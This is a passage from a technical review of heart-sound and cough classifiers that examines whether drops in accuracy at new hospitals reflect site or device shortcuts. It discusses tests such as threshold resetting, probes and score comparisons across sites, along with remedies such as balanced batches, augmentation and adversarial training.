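The spectrogram model did no better than guessing on PASCAL, and Siddiqui and Saha suggest that it had overfitted to the acoustics of the PhysioNet recordings. This was a fairly easy version of the test, because they first retrained the final layers of each model on PASCAL. A clinic that installed a model without retraining it might see worse results.

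All three accuracies they report on PASCAL are multiples of 1/88, which suggests a test set of 88 recordings. That is enough to separate 0.487 from 0.718 but not 0.678 from 0.718, so the advantage of using both inputs is uncertain. It is also doubtful because Khan and colleagues found that their rebuilt AudioFuse made almost no use of its spectrogram branch on PhysioNet data.

Published descriptions of the PASCAL recordings conflict. *AudioFuse* describes the part it used, Set B, as crowdsourced through a phone app. Han and colleagues say the app recordings are in Set A and that Set B was recorded in a clinic with a digital stethoscope. If Han and colleagues are right, recording conditions changed less than Siddiqui and Saha thought, which makes the spectrogram model's failure more worrying.

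Some outside collections can't show how a model would perform at a new hospital. *SS-DPPN* (2025) describes one such collection, HLS-CMDS, which has 535 heart and lung recordings from a clinical manikin. A good score on it would show that a model works with another recording setup, but not that it can diagnose patients.

### Models pretrained on other sounds (2025 and 2026)

Researchers now often start with a foundation model, a large network already trained on many hours of audio, usually without diagnostic labels. *Adapting Audio Foundation Models for Heart Sound Analysis* (Biermann, Han and Mascolo, 2025) tested whether such a model keeps its general usefulness after training on one heart-sound task. The model was OPERA, which had learned from more than 400 hours of breathing, coughs and lung sounds.

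They fine-tuned the whole OPERA network on one task. They then froze it and trained only a new final layer on each of the other tasks. For comparison, they did the same with the original OPERA. The table gives the AUC on each task, with bold figures for models fine-tuned and tested on the same task.

| OPERA fine-tuned on | PhysioNet 2016 | CirCor murmurs | CirCor overall diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
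| Nothing (original) | 0.831 | 0.673 | 0.571 |
| PhysioNet 2016 | **0.927** | 0.639 | 0.563 |
| CirCor murmurs | 0.622 | **0.757** | 0.562 |
| CirCor overall diagnosis | 0.630 | 0.628 | **0.606** |

Fine-tuning improved every model on its own task and made it worse on the others. In the most striking case, the model fine-tuned on CirCor murmurs had an AUC of 0.622 on PhysioNet 2016. The original OPERA, which had not been trained on heart sounds, reached 0.831. The fine-tuned model did worse even though its new final layer had been trained on PhysioNet recordings. A model moved to PhysioNet without that step could do even worse.

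New equipment can't be the only cause. The two CirCor tasks use the same children and the same model of stethoscope, yet fine-tuning on either one slightly lowered the AUC on the other. Biermann and colleagues think training on each task leads the network to emphasise different features of the spectrogram.

The original OPERA's 0.831 on PhysioNet 2016 may also partly reflect the recording device. A rule that predicts from the site alone gets about 0.79 on that dataset, and a model trained on breathing might keep general features such as sounds that reveal the device. On CirCor murmurs, where all the recordings come from one model of stethoscope, the original OPERA reached only 0.673. But detecting murmurs is a different task, so the lower score doesn't prove that OPERA used the device.

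StethoLM (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a newer kind of model that combines an audio network with a medical language model to answer questions about a recording in words. Its heart-sound training data came mainly from CirCor and ZCHSound. The researchers tested it on 442 recordings from PhysioNet 2016 and 565 from BMD-HS, a collection from Bangladesh that includes adults with valve disease. They report that it substantially outperformed general-purpose models on unfamiliar collections, but those models had no specialised training in stethoscope sounds, so this is a weak test. A clinic would learn more from comparing StethoLM's own scores on familiar and unfamiliar recordings for the same task.

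### The pulmonary hypertension study (2026)

A 2026 conference paper contains a figure that is easy to misread. Giordano, Costa and colleagues, in *Quantifying Domain Shift in 3D-CNNs for Heart-Sound-Based Pulmonary Hypertension Detection*, tried to detect high pressure in the arteries that carry blood to the lungs. This pressure affects S2, so their network received only short pieces of sound around each S2. The abstract gives an AUC of 0.89 on one dataset and says that performance dropped to 0.48 when the team applied the network to a second. That sounds like one trained model failing at a new hospital, but the 0.48 belongs to a network trained and tested on the second dataset. The paper reports four experiments:

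| Training | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| First dataset | First dataset, leaving out one patient at a time | 0.89 |
| Second dataset | Second dataset, leaving out one patient at a time | 0.48 |
| First dataset | Second dataset, with no further training | 0.66 |
| First dataset, then final layers retrained on the second | Second dataset, leaving out one patient at a time | 0.50 |

The real result for a new site is 0.66, a large drop from 0.89 but better than either result from a network that had trained on recordings from the second hospital. Model D in the earlier invented examples had the same odd pattern, with better results at unseen sites than at familiar ones.

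The most likely explanation is that the second dataset was hard to learn from. The first has five-minute recordings from 42 sedated patients, and doctors had measured the pressure in all of them by threading a catheter into the heart. The second has 30-second recordings from 93 patients on an ordinary cardiology ward, made with a different stethoscope. Only 20 of these patients had the catheter measurement, and the others had an ultrasound diagnosis instead. Giordano and colleagues acknowledge that both the sounds and the labels were noisier in the second dataset.

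The samples are also small. By a standard approximation, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.53 to 0.79 for the AUC of 0.66, and about 0.35 to 0.61 for the AUC of 0.48. Leaving out one patient at a time can push the AUC of a useless model below 0.5. When the patient left out is ill, the training data contain a slightly smaller share of ill patients, so the model tends to give that patient a lower score.

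Giordano and colleagues used Grad-CAM to compare the parts of the input that most influenced the network with the parts where S2 was loudest. The correlation was 0.41 for the network trained on the first dataset, 0.34 when that network was applied unchanged to the second dataset, and 0.17 for the network trained on the second. The team concludes that training on the second dataset led the network to use shortcuts. But a shortcut should still work on other patients from the same hospital, and this network's AUC of 0.48 suggests that it learned nothing that did. It may have memorised its training patients instead.

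The two sets of inputs did not differ notably in simple descriptive statistics, so the team couldn't have foreseen the drop from 0.89 to 0.66 by comparing the recordings that way.

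## Does a drop at a new site prove that the model used a shortcut?

A drop at a new site does not prove that the model used a shortcut. A model that has learned genuine signs of heart disease can also do badly there, because the sensor, the patients and the definition of "abnormal" may all change at once.

Kutlu and Çolak (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification*, found a large drop where the recording site could hardly have served as a proxy for disease. They trained nine neural networks to detect murmurs in CirCor recordings, which were all made in one region of Brazil with one model of stethoscope. One network, CNN-BiLSTM, had an AUC of 0.903 on new CirCor patients but only 0.727 on PhysioNet 2016, where the best of the nine reached 0.738.

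### Other reasons for a drop

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The new sensor hides or distorts signs of disease | The same people get less accurate results on the new sensor |
| The new site has other diseases, ages or degrees of severity | Results are good for some diagnoses and poor for others |
| "Abnormal" means something else there | The model misses a whole category of patients |
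| The threshold no longer fits | The AUC stays high, but the model flags nearly everyone or nearly no one |
| Leaving out the site removed too much training data | A model trained on equally few recordings from all sites also does badly |
| The test site is too small | The confidence interval includes the old score |
| The model used site as a proxy for disease | Healthy people get higher scores at sites with more illness |

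Several of these can be true at once.

The clearest evidence about sensors comes from *Why ML-based cough models do not generalize* (Zhang, Teijeiro and colleagues, 2026), which used a collection of coughs from Zambia. Staff there often recorded the same person on an audio recorder and three phones at once. Networks trained on one device generally did worse on the others. When tested on the audio recorder's recordings, networks trained on a single phone had AUCs of 0.655 to 0.725, depending on the phone. Nearly the same people appear in each phone's recordings, so the device gives a network almost no information about who has tuberculosis. This rules out a device shortcut as the explanation for the drop, but distortion of the coughs could still explain it.

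Noise can similarly degrade heart sounds. Shariat Panah and colleagues mixed 16 clean heart recordings with 21 kinds of noise at ten levels, making 3,360 versions. They added the same noises to normal and abnormal heart sounds, so the noise gave no clue to the diagnosis, yet some kinds still reduced the classifiers' performance more than others. The kinds that reduced it most were also the ones doctors had found most disruptive. This suggests that the noise hid real evidence, though the test recordings came from only eight original heart sounds.

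The mix of diseases can matter even more than the equipment. Kutlu and Çolak also tested their networks on Yaseen 2018, a collection with 200 normal recordings and 200 of each of four valve diseases. CNN-BiLSTM's results varied enormously between them:

| Disease | Share flagged | AUC against normal recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowed aortic valve | 92.5% | 0.982 |
| Leaking mitral valve | 73.5% | 0.945 |
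| Narrowed mitral valve | 17.0% | 0.780 |
| Mitral valve prolapse | 5.5% | 0.518 |

The network's overall AUC of 0.806 is the average of these four. It would seem excellent at a hospital that saw mostly narrowed aortic valves and useless at one that saw mostly prolapse, even if both used the same stethoscope.

Age may also contribute to the drop, since CirCor patients are mostly children and PhysioNet patients mostly adults. Kutlu and Çolak therefore reversed the direction for two of their networks, training them on PhysioNet and testing them on CirCor. The AUCs were 0.677 and 0.612, so moving from children to adults can't explain the whole drop.

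The definition of "abnormal" may explain much of the drop on PhysioNet. The networks learned to detect murmurs, and even a perfect murmur detector would have an AUC of only about 0.784 on that collection, because its coronary patients usually have no murmur. The best network's AUC was 0.738, not far below that limit. Other collections have similar problems. To compare four of them, Han and colleagues had to count extra heartbeats and extra heart sounds in PASCAL as abnormal, although a person can have either without a murmur.

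Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the population from that of the audio. They trained a logistic regression on nine facts about each person, such as age, HIV status and weight loss, but no audio. Its AUC fell from 0.75 in Zambia, where it was trained, to 0.65 on a Kenyan collection and 0.66 on CODA, a collection from several countries in Asia and Africa. The AUC of their best cough network fell from 0.76 to 0.63 on spontaneous Kenyan coughs and 0.58 on CODA. They conclude that recording conditions are probably the main cause of the network's poor results elsewhere.

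That conclusion is plausible but uncertain. The model without sound also lost about 0.1, so the change in population contributed to the drop too. The cough network scored 0.74 on Kenyan coughs produced on request, as the Zambian coughs were, so the type of cough may matter as much as the microphone.

### Which explanation fits the known failures?

Kay and Agarwal's program did badly after they left out site e, but this removed most of the training data as well as a type of sensor. Training the same program on an equally small sample from all six sites would show how much of the poor performance came from having less data. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar control, comparing a network trained on three devices with one trained on the same number of coughs from a single device. The network trained on three devices did better on an unfamiliar device, so the amount of data did not cause the difference.

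Plesinger and colleagues' entry classified nearly every recording from the two unseen sites as normal. A shortcut could cause this, but so could a badly placed threshold. Suppose a model gives every ill person at a new site a score of 0.3 and every healthy person 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, it misses every ill person, even though it ranks them all above the healthy people. The competition's official results can't show which explanation is right because, as Liu and colleagues explain, the programs output only a label of normal, abnormal or unsure for each recording. Measuring the ranking with an AUC requires the underlying scores.

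For site c, there is little to explain, because seven normal recordings are too few for a reliable score.

### Resetting the threshold

Researchers who have the model's scores can check the threshold directly. They apply the model unchanged to the new site, find the threshold that gives the best balanced score there, and measure the improvement. A large improvement means the model still ranked ill people above healthy ones.

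Kutlu and Çolak did this for all nine networks. At the usual threshold of 0.5, Hybrid-MLP flagged only 0.4 per cent of the abnormal Yaseen recordings. With the best threshold, it flagged 81.9 per cent and correctly classified 98.5 per cent of the normal ones. A new clinic would need labelled recordings of its own to find that threshold. When the team used the threshold that had worked best on CirCor, the balanced score stayed at 0.50.

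On PhysioNet, the best threshold raised the balanced score by only 0.022 on average, and no network got above 0.682. Kutlu and Çolak conclude that these networks couldn't tell the two groups apart. But they set a single threshold for recordings from six sites. If differences in equipment raised a network's output scores at some sites and lowered them at others, one threshold would fit none of the sites well, even if the network ranked the recordings within each site well. A separate threshold and AUC for each site would show whether this happened.

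This test has two weaknesses. Choosing a threshold and measuring the result on the same recordings makes the result look too good, especially at a small site. A good ranking can also come from a shortcut that happens to work at the new site. This may happen with the Yaseen dataset, which was compiled from online and educational sources. If its normal and abnormal recordings came from different sources, a model could separate them by sound quality.

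The within-site AUC does not require choosing a threshold or comparing sites, but a high AUC at site e could still come from the change of sensor.

### Do healthy people score higher where more people are ill?

A model that detects only disease should give healthy people similar scores at every site. If a model uses the site as a proxy for disease, healthy people will get higher scores at sites with more illness.

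Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in CODA, where both the phones and the rate of tuberculosis differed between countries. They built a close copy of the best entry from an earlier competition and averaged its predicted probabilities of tuberculosis for each country. For every 10-point rise in a country's tuberculosis rate, the average rose by 12 percentage points among people without the disease and 13 points among people with it. The country's rate accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the averages for people without the disease and 89 per cent for those with it.

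This is much better evidence of a shortcut than a drop in accuracy, and it requires only the model's scores, the labels and the site names. But CODA covers only seven countries, so a few points determine the line. People without tuberculosis in a high-rate country may also be more likely to have other lung diseases, which could raise their scores for a legitimate reason.

Anyone with a trained heart-sound model could make the same comparison on the PhysioNet collection. If healthy people at site a, where 71 per cent of recordings are abnormal, got much higher scores than healthy people at site b, where 21 per cent are, that would be a warning sign of a shortcut. Comparing people within age groups would help rule out differences between the people at each site.

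### Breaking or reversing the link

Another approach is to retrain the model on data in which the site doesn't predict the diagnosis. If the original model relied on the link between site and diagnosis, the retrained model should have a lower pooled score but do as well or better at unseen sites.

Zhang and colleagues balanced their cough data by both country and diagnosis. A 10-point rise in a country's rate of tuberculosis then raised the average prediction by only 3.3 points. But they had also changed the network, removed frequencies above 8,000 Hz and trimmed the recordings more closely around each cough, so the improvement can't be credited to the balancing alone.

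The PhysioNet organisers probably balanced their data by site too. Suppose one takes equal numbers of normal and abnormal recordings from each site, as many as its smaller group allows. From site a to site f, that gives:

117 + 104 + 7 + 27 + 183 + 34 = 472 of each

The organisers trained and tested their sample program on 472 normal and 472 abnormal recordings. If they chose the recordings this way, the site letter alone would score 0.50 on that selection, not the 0.74 it scores on the full collection. The program's 0.71 would then be a better result than the earlier comparison suggested, and the site letter would not explain its fall to 0.59 at unseen sites.

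Site e could still be part of that explanation, because balancing the two diagnoses there doesn't balance the sensors used to record them. However, the sample program used only the timings of the heart sounds, which should depend less on the microphone than a spectrogram does.

Reversing the link between site and diagnosis would be a stronger test. For instance, one could train a model on 90 abnormal and 10 normal recordings from site A, and 10 abnormal and 90 normal ones from site B. A second model would get the same numbers with the sites swapped. Both would then score recordings of healthy people from site A who were in neither training set. If the models used the site, the first would give these recordings higher scores for abnormality than the second.

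The exchange also changes which disease each model mostly learns, because site a's patients have mainly valve disease and site b's have coronary artery disease. Scores for healthy people from a third site would help to correct for this. Any difference between the models there can't come from recognising site a or b, unless the third site's equipment sounds like one of theirs. Zech and colleagues reversed the link in their X-ray experiment, making pneumonia more common at Mount Sinai in some training sets and at the NIH in others.

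### Changing the sound

The tests so far compare groups of recordings. It is also possible to alter a recording and see how a trained model's score changes.

One way to test for a shortcut is to remove the heart sounds from the recordings. A program first marks S1 and S2, and the researcher keeps only stretches of background with no heart sound or murmur. A model that relies on heart sounds should do no better than chance on what remains. If it can still separate ill from healthy people, it must be using the room, the device or something else in the background.

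Such background is hard to isolate because murmurs occur between S1 and S2 and can be too faint to notice. Some of the remaining background sound may also be evidence of illness. Humayun and colleagues list breathing, coughing and swallowing among the noises in heart recordings, and a patient with a failing heart may breathe differently from a healthy volunteer.

A model may also respond unpredictably to a kind of sound that was absent from its training data. Khan and colleagues faced a similar problem when they blanked out one of their model's two inputs. To check the result, they replaced that input's internal features with an average, and then with features from other recordings. All three methods gave AUCs between 0.45 and 0.54, which is close to chance. With heart sounds, one could likewise fill the gaps with background from other recordings at the same site.

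The opposite approach keeps the heart and changes the apparent device. Since a device adds a roughly fixed number of decibels to each frequency band, one can exchange the profiles of two sites:

new level = old level − average at old site + average at new site

For example, one could give a healthy person's recording from site b the average spectrum of site a. If the model then scores the recording much higher, it is using the spectrum as a sign of disease. The averages should come only from healthy people, because otherwise the exchange would also add some of site a's murmurs.

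Even then, the averages include differences in age and background noise as well as differences between devices. The calculation can't restore frequencies that a stethoscope failed to record, and the altered sound may be unlike anything in the training data. A useful control is to exchange profiles between two random halves of one site's recordings, which should hardly change the scores.

Engineers can also swap the sensor physically. *Frog vocal sacs-inspired soft acoustic system with continuously tunable resonance* describes playing 800 heart recordings through a loudspeaker and re-recording them with a commercial stethoscope and with an experimental sensor in two settings. All three versions contain the same hearts and diagnoses, so running one fixed classifier on them would isolate the effect of the sensor. But the loudspeaker and the original stethoscope would leave traces in every version,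 and the replayed sound wouldn't pass through a chest wall.

### Looking inside the network

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal features. To test for site information, they would freeze the heart-sound network, collect its features for healthy people only, and train the probe to predict the recording site. Including only healthy people prevents the probe from using the diagnosis to predict the site.

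A probe's score is hard to interpret without the score from an untrained copy of the network. When Khan and colleagues probed their spectrogram branch for the diagnosis, the AUC was 0.790 before training and 0.800 after training as part of the full model, which was no real improvement. When they trained the branch alone, the AUC was 0.916. A probe for recording site needs the same control. If it scores higher on the trained network than on the untrained copy, training has made the site easier to identify, but the network may still not use that information in its diagnosis.

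Probes for disease can have the reverse problem. Kutlu and Çolak's own design, PCG-MambaConformer, had an AUC of only 0.601 on PhysioNet, but a logistic regression they fitted to its internal features using PhysioNet's labels had an AUC of 0.925. They conclude that the network had captured the evidence of disease but put its decision boundary in the wrong place. The regression could instead have learned to recognise the sites. Predicting disease from the site letter alone gives an AUC of 0.786 on this collection, and adding the division within site e raises it to 0.957.

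A map of the features cannot replace these tests, because a network can evidently separate two collections in its features and still work on both. On Kutlu and Çolak's map, the Yaseen recordings lie farther from the CirCor recordings than the PhysioNet recordings do, yet the network trained on CirCor scored 0.985 on Yaseen.

Saliency maps, such as those from Grad-CAM, are the weakest of these tests. Kutlu and Çolak show maps for four Yaseen recordings, in which the network responded mainly to the heart sounds rather than the background. They take this to support the view that it used real heart-sound structure rather than a spurious cue. But the network had classified all four recordings correctly, and Yaseen is the collection on which it did best. A stethoscope also changes the tone of the heart sounds, so a network that recognised the device could produce the same maps.

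Giordano and colleagues proposed measuring how well a model will transfer by how closely such maps match the loud parts of the input. Their results are mixed. The correlation was 0.34 both for the network they applied unchanged to the second hospital (AUC 0.66) and for the one they retrained there (AUC 0.50). A second measure, the overlap between the two areas, did fall, however, from 0.22 to 0.14. Four experiments are too few to establish a general rule, and a model can respond to the right part of a sound for the wrong reason.

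### Shortcuts that every site shares

A model can also do well at every unseen site and still rely on a shortcut. Suppose six hospitals each record their patients on a busy ward and their healthy volunteers in a quiet office. A model that treats background noise as a sign of disease will pass all six rounds of a leave-one-site-out test, but it will flag healthy people as sick at a noisy clinic.

The way researchers recruit people can create such a pattern. In *Development and validation of AI-Enhanced auscultation for valvular heart disease screening*, McDonald, Gales and colleagues (2026) describe a network that detects significant valve disease with an AUC of 0.83. Their 1,767 British patients came from several hospitals and from primary care:

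| Recruited through | With significant valve disease | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 692 | 312 |
| Primary care | 101 | 662 |

A rule that flags every hospital patient would have a sensitivity of 0.87, a specificity of 0.68 and a balanced score of 0.78 on the whole group. Leaving out one hospital at a time wouldn't reveal this shortcut, because the rule would still work on the remaining data.

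The network probably does more than recognise the setting. About four fifths of the newly recruited patients, from whom the team drew its test set, came from hospitals, so the setting would be less helpful there. The network also detected 98 per cent of severely narrowed aortic valves but only 45 per cent of severely leaking ones. A network that only recognised hospitals should flag both groups at similar rates, unless they came from different settings. The 45 per cent figure is based on 11 patients, but the difference is large and consistent with narrowed valves usually being easier to hear. Separate AUCs for hospital and primary-care patients would show how much the setting contributed.

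Two other features of the study could produce shortcuts shared across sites. The staff who made the recordings could know the patient's results, and someone who expects a murmur may position the stethoscope more carefully. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, was present in 19 per cent of people with significant valve disease and 3 per cent of the others. Using the rhythm would improve a model's predictions somewhat at almost any hospital, but it wouldn't help the model find valve disease in people with a regular heartbeat.

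Age can be an even stronger cue. In the *Cardiac Function Dataset*, from the University of Coimbra, the healthy subjects have a mean age of 29.7 years (standard deviation 8.5), and the cardiac patients 59.0 (17.2). If the ages in each group roughly follow a bell curve, the probability that a random patient is older than a random healthy subject is:

Φ(29.3 / √(8.5² + 17.2²)) = Φ(1.52) ≈ 0.94

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value, so age alone would have an AUC of about 0.94. Heart rate and the acoustics of the chest both vary with age, so a model could estimate age from a recording. If other hospitals also compared young volunteers with older patients, that model would seem to detect heart disease at all of them.

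One of Kutlu and Çolak's results may be due to a shared shortcut. They counted 131 CirCor recordings as abnormal because the annotator couldn't rule out a murmur, and such recordings tend to be noisy. When they removed these and retrained CNN-BiLSTM, its AUC rose from 0.903 to 0.965 on CirCor but fell from 0.727 to 0.662 on PhysioNet. They suggest that the unclear recordings had made the network more robust. The network may instead have learned to treat noise as a sign of disease. That could help on PhysioNet, where most of the healthy recordings come from site e's laboratory. Comparing the network's scores for healthy people in quiet and noisy recordings would help decide between these explanations.

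To find a shared shortcut, researchers have to divide the test data by the suspected cue instead of by site. They can check for age by comparing ill and healthy people of similar ages, and for noise by comparing recordings with similar backgrounds. If the model's AUC is much lower within these groups than overall, the cue probably accounted for part of its score.

A study can also prevent some of these shortcuts by recruiting everyone in the same way. *Heart murmurs in the general population* describes a Norwegian study that invited residents of Tromsø aged 40 or over and chose most of its participants at random. They had heart recordings and an ultrasound examination in the same survey, so the researchers didn't have to combine hospital patients with separately recruited volunteers. Older participants are still more likely to have valve disease, so a model trained on such data could use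 age as a shortcut.

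## Can training make a model ignore the site?

No training method has yet made a heart-sound model reliably ignore the recording site. Several methods raise scores at the sites that supplied the training data, but a model can improve there by fitting those sites better. Tests at unseen sites are more informative, and the gains there have been small or doubtful.

### Balanced batches

A network learns from small batches of examples, and in a random batch from the PhysioNet collection, most examples come from healthy subjects at site e. Humayun and colleagues instead filled each batch with five normal and five abnormal heartbeats from each of the six sites. Knowing the site doesn't help predict the diagnosis within such a batch, so training no longer rewards the network for recognising the site.

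The team tried balanced batches on their copy of the 2016 winner. On 301 held-out recordings from familiar sites, the balanced score rose from 0.735 to 0.798. Accuracy rose from 60 to 71 per cent at site a and from 63 to 70 per cent at site b, but fell from 100 to 97.5 per cent at site e. The team then tested both versions on 682 recordings from the Shenzhen hospital, whose stethoscope was not in the training data. The model scored 0.464 with ordinary batches and 0.480 with balanced ones, both slightly worse than guessing.

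Balancing by site letter has two weaknesses in this collection. Site e's patients and healthy subjects were recorded with different sensors, so the sensor still indicates the diagnosis in a sixth of every batch. Site c has at most seven normal recordings, which must fill a twelfth of every batch, so they are repeated so often that the network may memorise them.

### Filters that the network learns

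The 2016 winner first split the sound into four frequency bands with fixed filters. Humayun and colleagues let training adjust these filters so that the network could give less weight to frequencies that reflect the device more than the heart. They tried six filter designs, all with balanced batches. Most of the designs delay every frequency by the same amount, which preserves the shape of a murmur. Another design, the gammatone filter, is modeled on the inner ear and has only four adjustable numbers.

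The table compares balanced scores for some of these systems and an older one built from support vector machines, a kind of classifier that predates deep networks.

| System | Familiar sites | Shenzhen (unseen) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed filters, ordinary batches | 0.735 | 0.464 |
| Fixed filters, balanced batches | 0.798 | 0.480 |
| Learned filters, best design at familiar sites | 0.815 | 0.494 |
| Learned gammatone filters | 0.795 | 0.554 |
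| Older system | 0.675 | 0.548 |

The older system has the lowest score at familiar sites and almost the highest at the unseen one. A developer who chose by results at familiar sites would have picked a system that was no better than guessing in Shenzhen.

The gammatone result is also weak evidence. Only 116 of the Shenzhen recordings are normal, so the score of 0.554 is uncertain by about 0.05 either way, even if every recording came from a different person. The score is also the best from six designs, and the team found no significant difference between that design and one version of the older system.

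But Shenzhen may be an unusually hard test. Some of its normal recordings are so noisy that the team could not hear any heart sounds. When they added a tenth of the Shenzhen recordings to the training data, the gammatone network still scored only 0.60 on the rest. Leaving out each PhysioNet site in turn would be a fairer test of learned filters.

### Correcting for the sensor and the noise

Noise is added to the sound, and the device multiplies both. Taking logarithms therefore separates out the device's effect but not the noise. Azam and colleagues gave a network each recording both with and without the logarithm, expecting it to handle the device better in the first version and noise better in the second. They also used balanced batches. Their best combination had a balanced score of 0.851, compared with 0.798 for the rebuilt 2016 winner with balanced batches.

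Most of that gain came from changing the network. Their deeper network scored 0.846 with logarithmic energies alone. Adding the plain energies lowered the score to 0.832, although their theory most directly supports that combination. The 0.851 came from combining plain energies with MFCCs, the compact summary of the logarithmic spectrum. The team compared ten inputs with the earlier system, and only this one improved on it significantly (p = 0.037). If the ten tests were independent and no input made any difference, at least one result that strong would occur about three times in ten.

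All of these scores come from familiar sites, so they can't show whether the correction works on a new stethoscope.

### Training on altered copies

Data augmentation, which artificially varies the recording conditions, is another way to make a network less sensitive to them. Koike and colleagues tested it with the stricter method of leaving out one site at a time. Each alteration imitates something that happens in practice. For instance, blanking out a frequency band imitates interference from a medical machine, blanking out a moment imitates a knock on the microphone, and slowly raising and lowering the volume imitates the effect of breathing.

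They also tried simply standardising each spectrogram by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The table gives average balanced scores, calculated from their results for each site. The last column leaves out sites c and d, which have only 86 recordings between them.

| Change to the recordings | All six sites | Four larger sites |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.560 | 0.535 |
| Standardising | 0.593 | 0.563 |
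| Blanking frequency bands | 0.604 | 0.550 |
| Blanking moments | 0.588 | 0.542 |
| All alterations together | 0.592 | 0.580 |

Blanking frequency bands had the best overall average, but mostly because of its results at the two tiny sites. Combining all the alterations worked best at the four larger sites, where it added about 0.045.

The paper's abstract reports a larger improvement, with average gains of 20.0 per cent in sensitivity and 7.9 per cent in specificity over the six sites, significant at four of them. In its tables, sensitivity rose from 35.2 to 51.6 per cent (16.4 points) and specificity from 60.2 to 64.1 per cent (3.9 points). The abstract's figures match neither these point gains nor the relative changes.

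The specificity column also appears to contain a different measure. It gives 95.6 per cent for site e, but the paper's breakdown of the answers shows that the network classified only 36.6 per cent of the normal recordings there as normal. The column closely matches the share of "normal" answers that were correct, which is high at site e because most people there are healthy. The balanced scores imply that the true specificity fell from about 77 to 67 per cent.

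The altered copies therefore made the network flag more people, both ill and healthy, with a small net benefit. The four significant results are for sensitivity alone. The balanced score improved significantly only at site e.

A newer technique, MixStyle, makes similar changes inside the network by blending the average level and spread of the features from different recordings. *iMedic* (2025) uses it to train one lung-sound model on recordings from both stethoscopes and smartphones. The model is meant for smartphones, so its training data already includes the type of device it will be used on.

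### Penalising features that reveal the site

The most direct approach is adversarial training. A feature network turns each recording into a set of numbers, and two classifiers use those numbers, one to predict the disease and the other to predict the site. Training adjusts the feature network to reduce:

L = L_disease − λ L_site

Here L_disease is the error in predicting the disease, L_site is the error in predicting the site, and λ sets the weight of L_site. Because of the minus sign, the feature network's loss falls when the site becomes harder to predict. Meanwhile, training adjusts the site classifier to minimize L_site, so the features must make the site hard to predict even for a classifier that keeps improving.

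Engineers usually train a model to ignore the site by adding a gradient reversal layer, which passes the features to the site classifier unchanged but reverses the training signal on its way back. *Towards adversarial learning of speaker-invariant representation for speech emotion recognition* (2019) uses one to hide who is speaking. *Towards a Generalizable Speech Marker for Parkinson's Disease Diagnosis* (2025) applies the same method to speech from several sources.

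Penalising a network for revealing the recording site can make it discard real evidence of disease when site and diagnosis are strongly linked. Suppose hospital A records 90 ill people and 10 healthy ones, and hospital B records 10 ill and 90 healthy. A network that detects the disease perfectly flags 90 people at A and 10 at B. Guessing "A" for each flagged person and "B" for everyone else would identify the hospital correctly 90 per cent of the time, so the penalty discourages perfect diagnosis.

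To hide the hospital completely, the network has to flag the same number of people at both. If it flags 50 at each, it misses at least 40 ill people at A and raises at least 40 false alarms at B. That makes 80 errors among 200 people, and no other choice gives fewer:

error rate at A + error rate at B ≥ |share ill at A − share ill at B| = 0.8

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a general limit of this kind for two data sources, and *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020) gives one for several training sources. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls such methods "fundamentally flawed" when the share of each diagnosis differs between sources.

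The same reasoning applies to the PhysioNet counts. Even a network able to detect every disease in the collection would have a balanced score of at most 0.76 if it had to flag the same share of recordings at every site. It would reach that score by flagging 21 per cent at each site. A rule that uses only the site letter scores 0.74. A real network with a small λ would remove only some of the site information, so its score would fall less, but it would keep more of the shortcut.

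Equal rates of illness remove this limit but don't guarantee success. The 2019 proof includes an example where the rates are equal and the features match perfectly, yet a model's error rates at the two sites add up to 1. A model that is always right at the first site is always wrong at the second, because ill people at one site have the same features as healthy people at the other. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) describes another case where matching the features gives results worse than guessing, although ordinary training would have worked.

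One remedy is to apply the penalty separately to ill and healthy people. In the two-hospital example, a perfect network flags every ill person and no healthy person, so within each group its answers don't indicate the hospital. This works less well in the PhysioNet collection, because "abnormal" mostly means valve disease at site a and coronary artery disease at sites b and e. Among the abnormal recordings, a murmur is a clue to the site, so even the separate penalty would penalize the network for detecting murmurs.

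*HeartSiam* (Yousefi Mashhoor and Ayatollahi, 2022) takes a related approach without a site classifier. It compares a recording from one site with two from another site, one with the same diagnosis and one with the opposite. Training moves the first recording's features closer to those of the recording with the same diagnosis and further from those of the other. The balanced score was 0.791 on recordings from sites seen in training, no better than the 0.798 that Humayun and colleagues got from balanced batches alone.

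There is little evidence on how well these methods work at unseen hospitals. *Towards Domain Generalization for ECG and EEG Classification* (2023) reviews earlier work on biological signals and finds that every study but one treated each patient, not each dataset, as a separate source. Training a model to ignore differences between patients may help it with new patients, but won't necessarily help it with a new hospital's equipment.

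### Using the site instead of hiding it

The exception was *Domain Generalization in Biosignal Classification* (Dissanayake, Fernando and colleagues, 2020), a study of heart sounds. It trained a separate classifier for each of the six PhysioNet sites, and another network to estimate which sites a new recording most resembled. The classifiers from those sites then voted on the diagnosis.

The team tested this on four databases not in the training data and reported accuracy gains of up to 16 percentage points. The table gives the best result for their main version, and an extra column shows the result of always answering "normal".

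| Unseen database | Comparison model | Voting by similar sites | Always "normal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human patients | 52.3% | 68.5% | 70.9% |
| Pregnant women | 84.0% | 85.8% | 93.3% |
| Fetuses | 84.9% | 95.0% | 98.8% |
| Animals | 49.6% | 51.6% | 52.5% |

Always answering "normal" would have been more accurate on all four, so the improvement may come from giving that answer more often rather than from recognising disease better. Balanced scores would show whether disease recognition improved.

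Three of the databases are also odd tests for a program trained mostly on valve and coronary disease. In one, for example, "abnormal" means a fetus with a fast heartbeat.

### Pretraining without diagnoses

In self-supervised pretraining, a network first learns from recordings without diagnoses. Ballas, Papapanagiotou and Diou (2023), in *On the Out-Of-Distribution Robustness of Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Phonocardiogram Signals*, made two altered versions of each five-second clip, for example by adding noise or filtering out some frequencies. The network learned to match the two versions of the same clip and to separate them from all others. The team then froze the network and trained a small classifier on its output, using labelled recordings.

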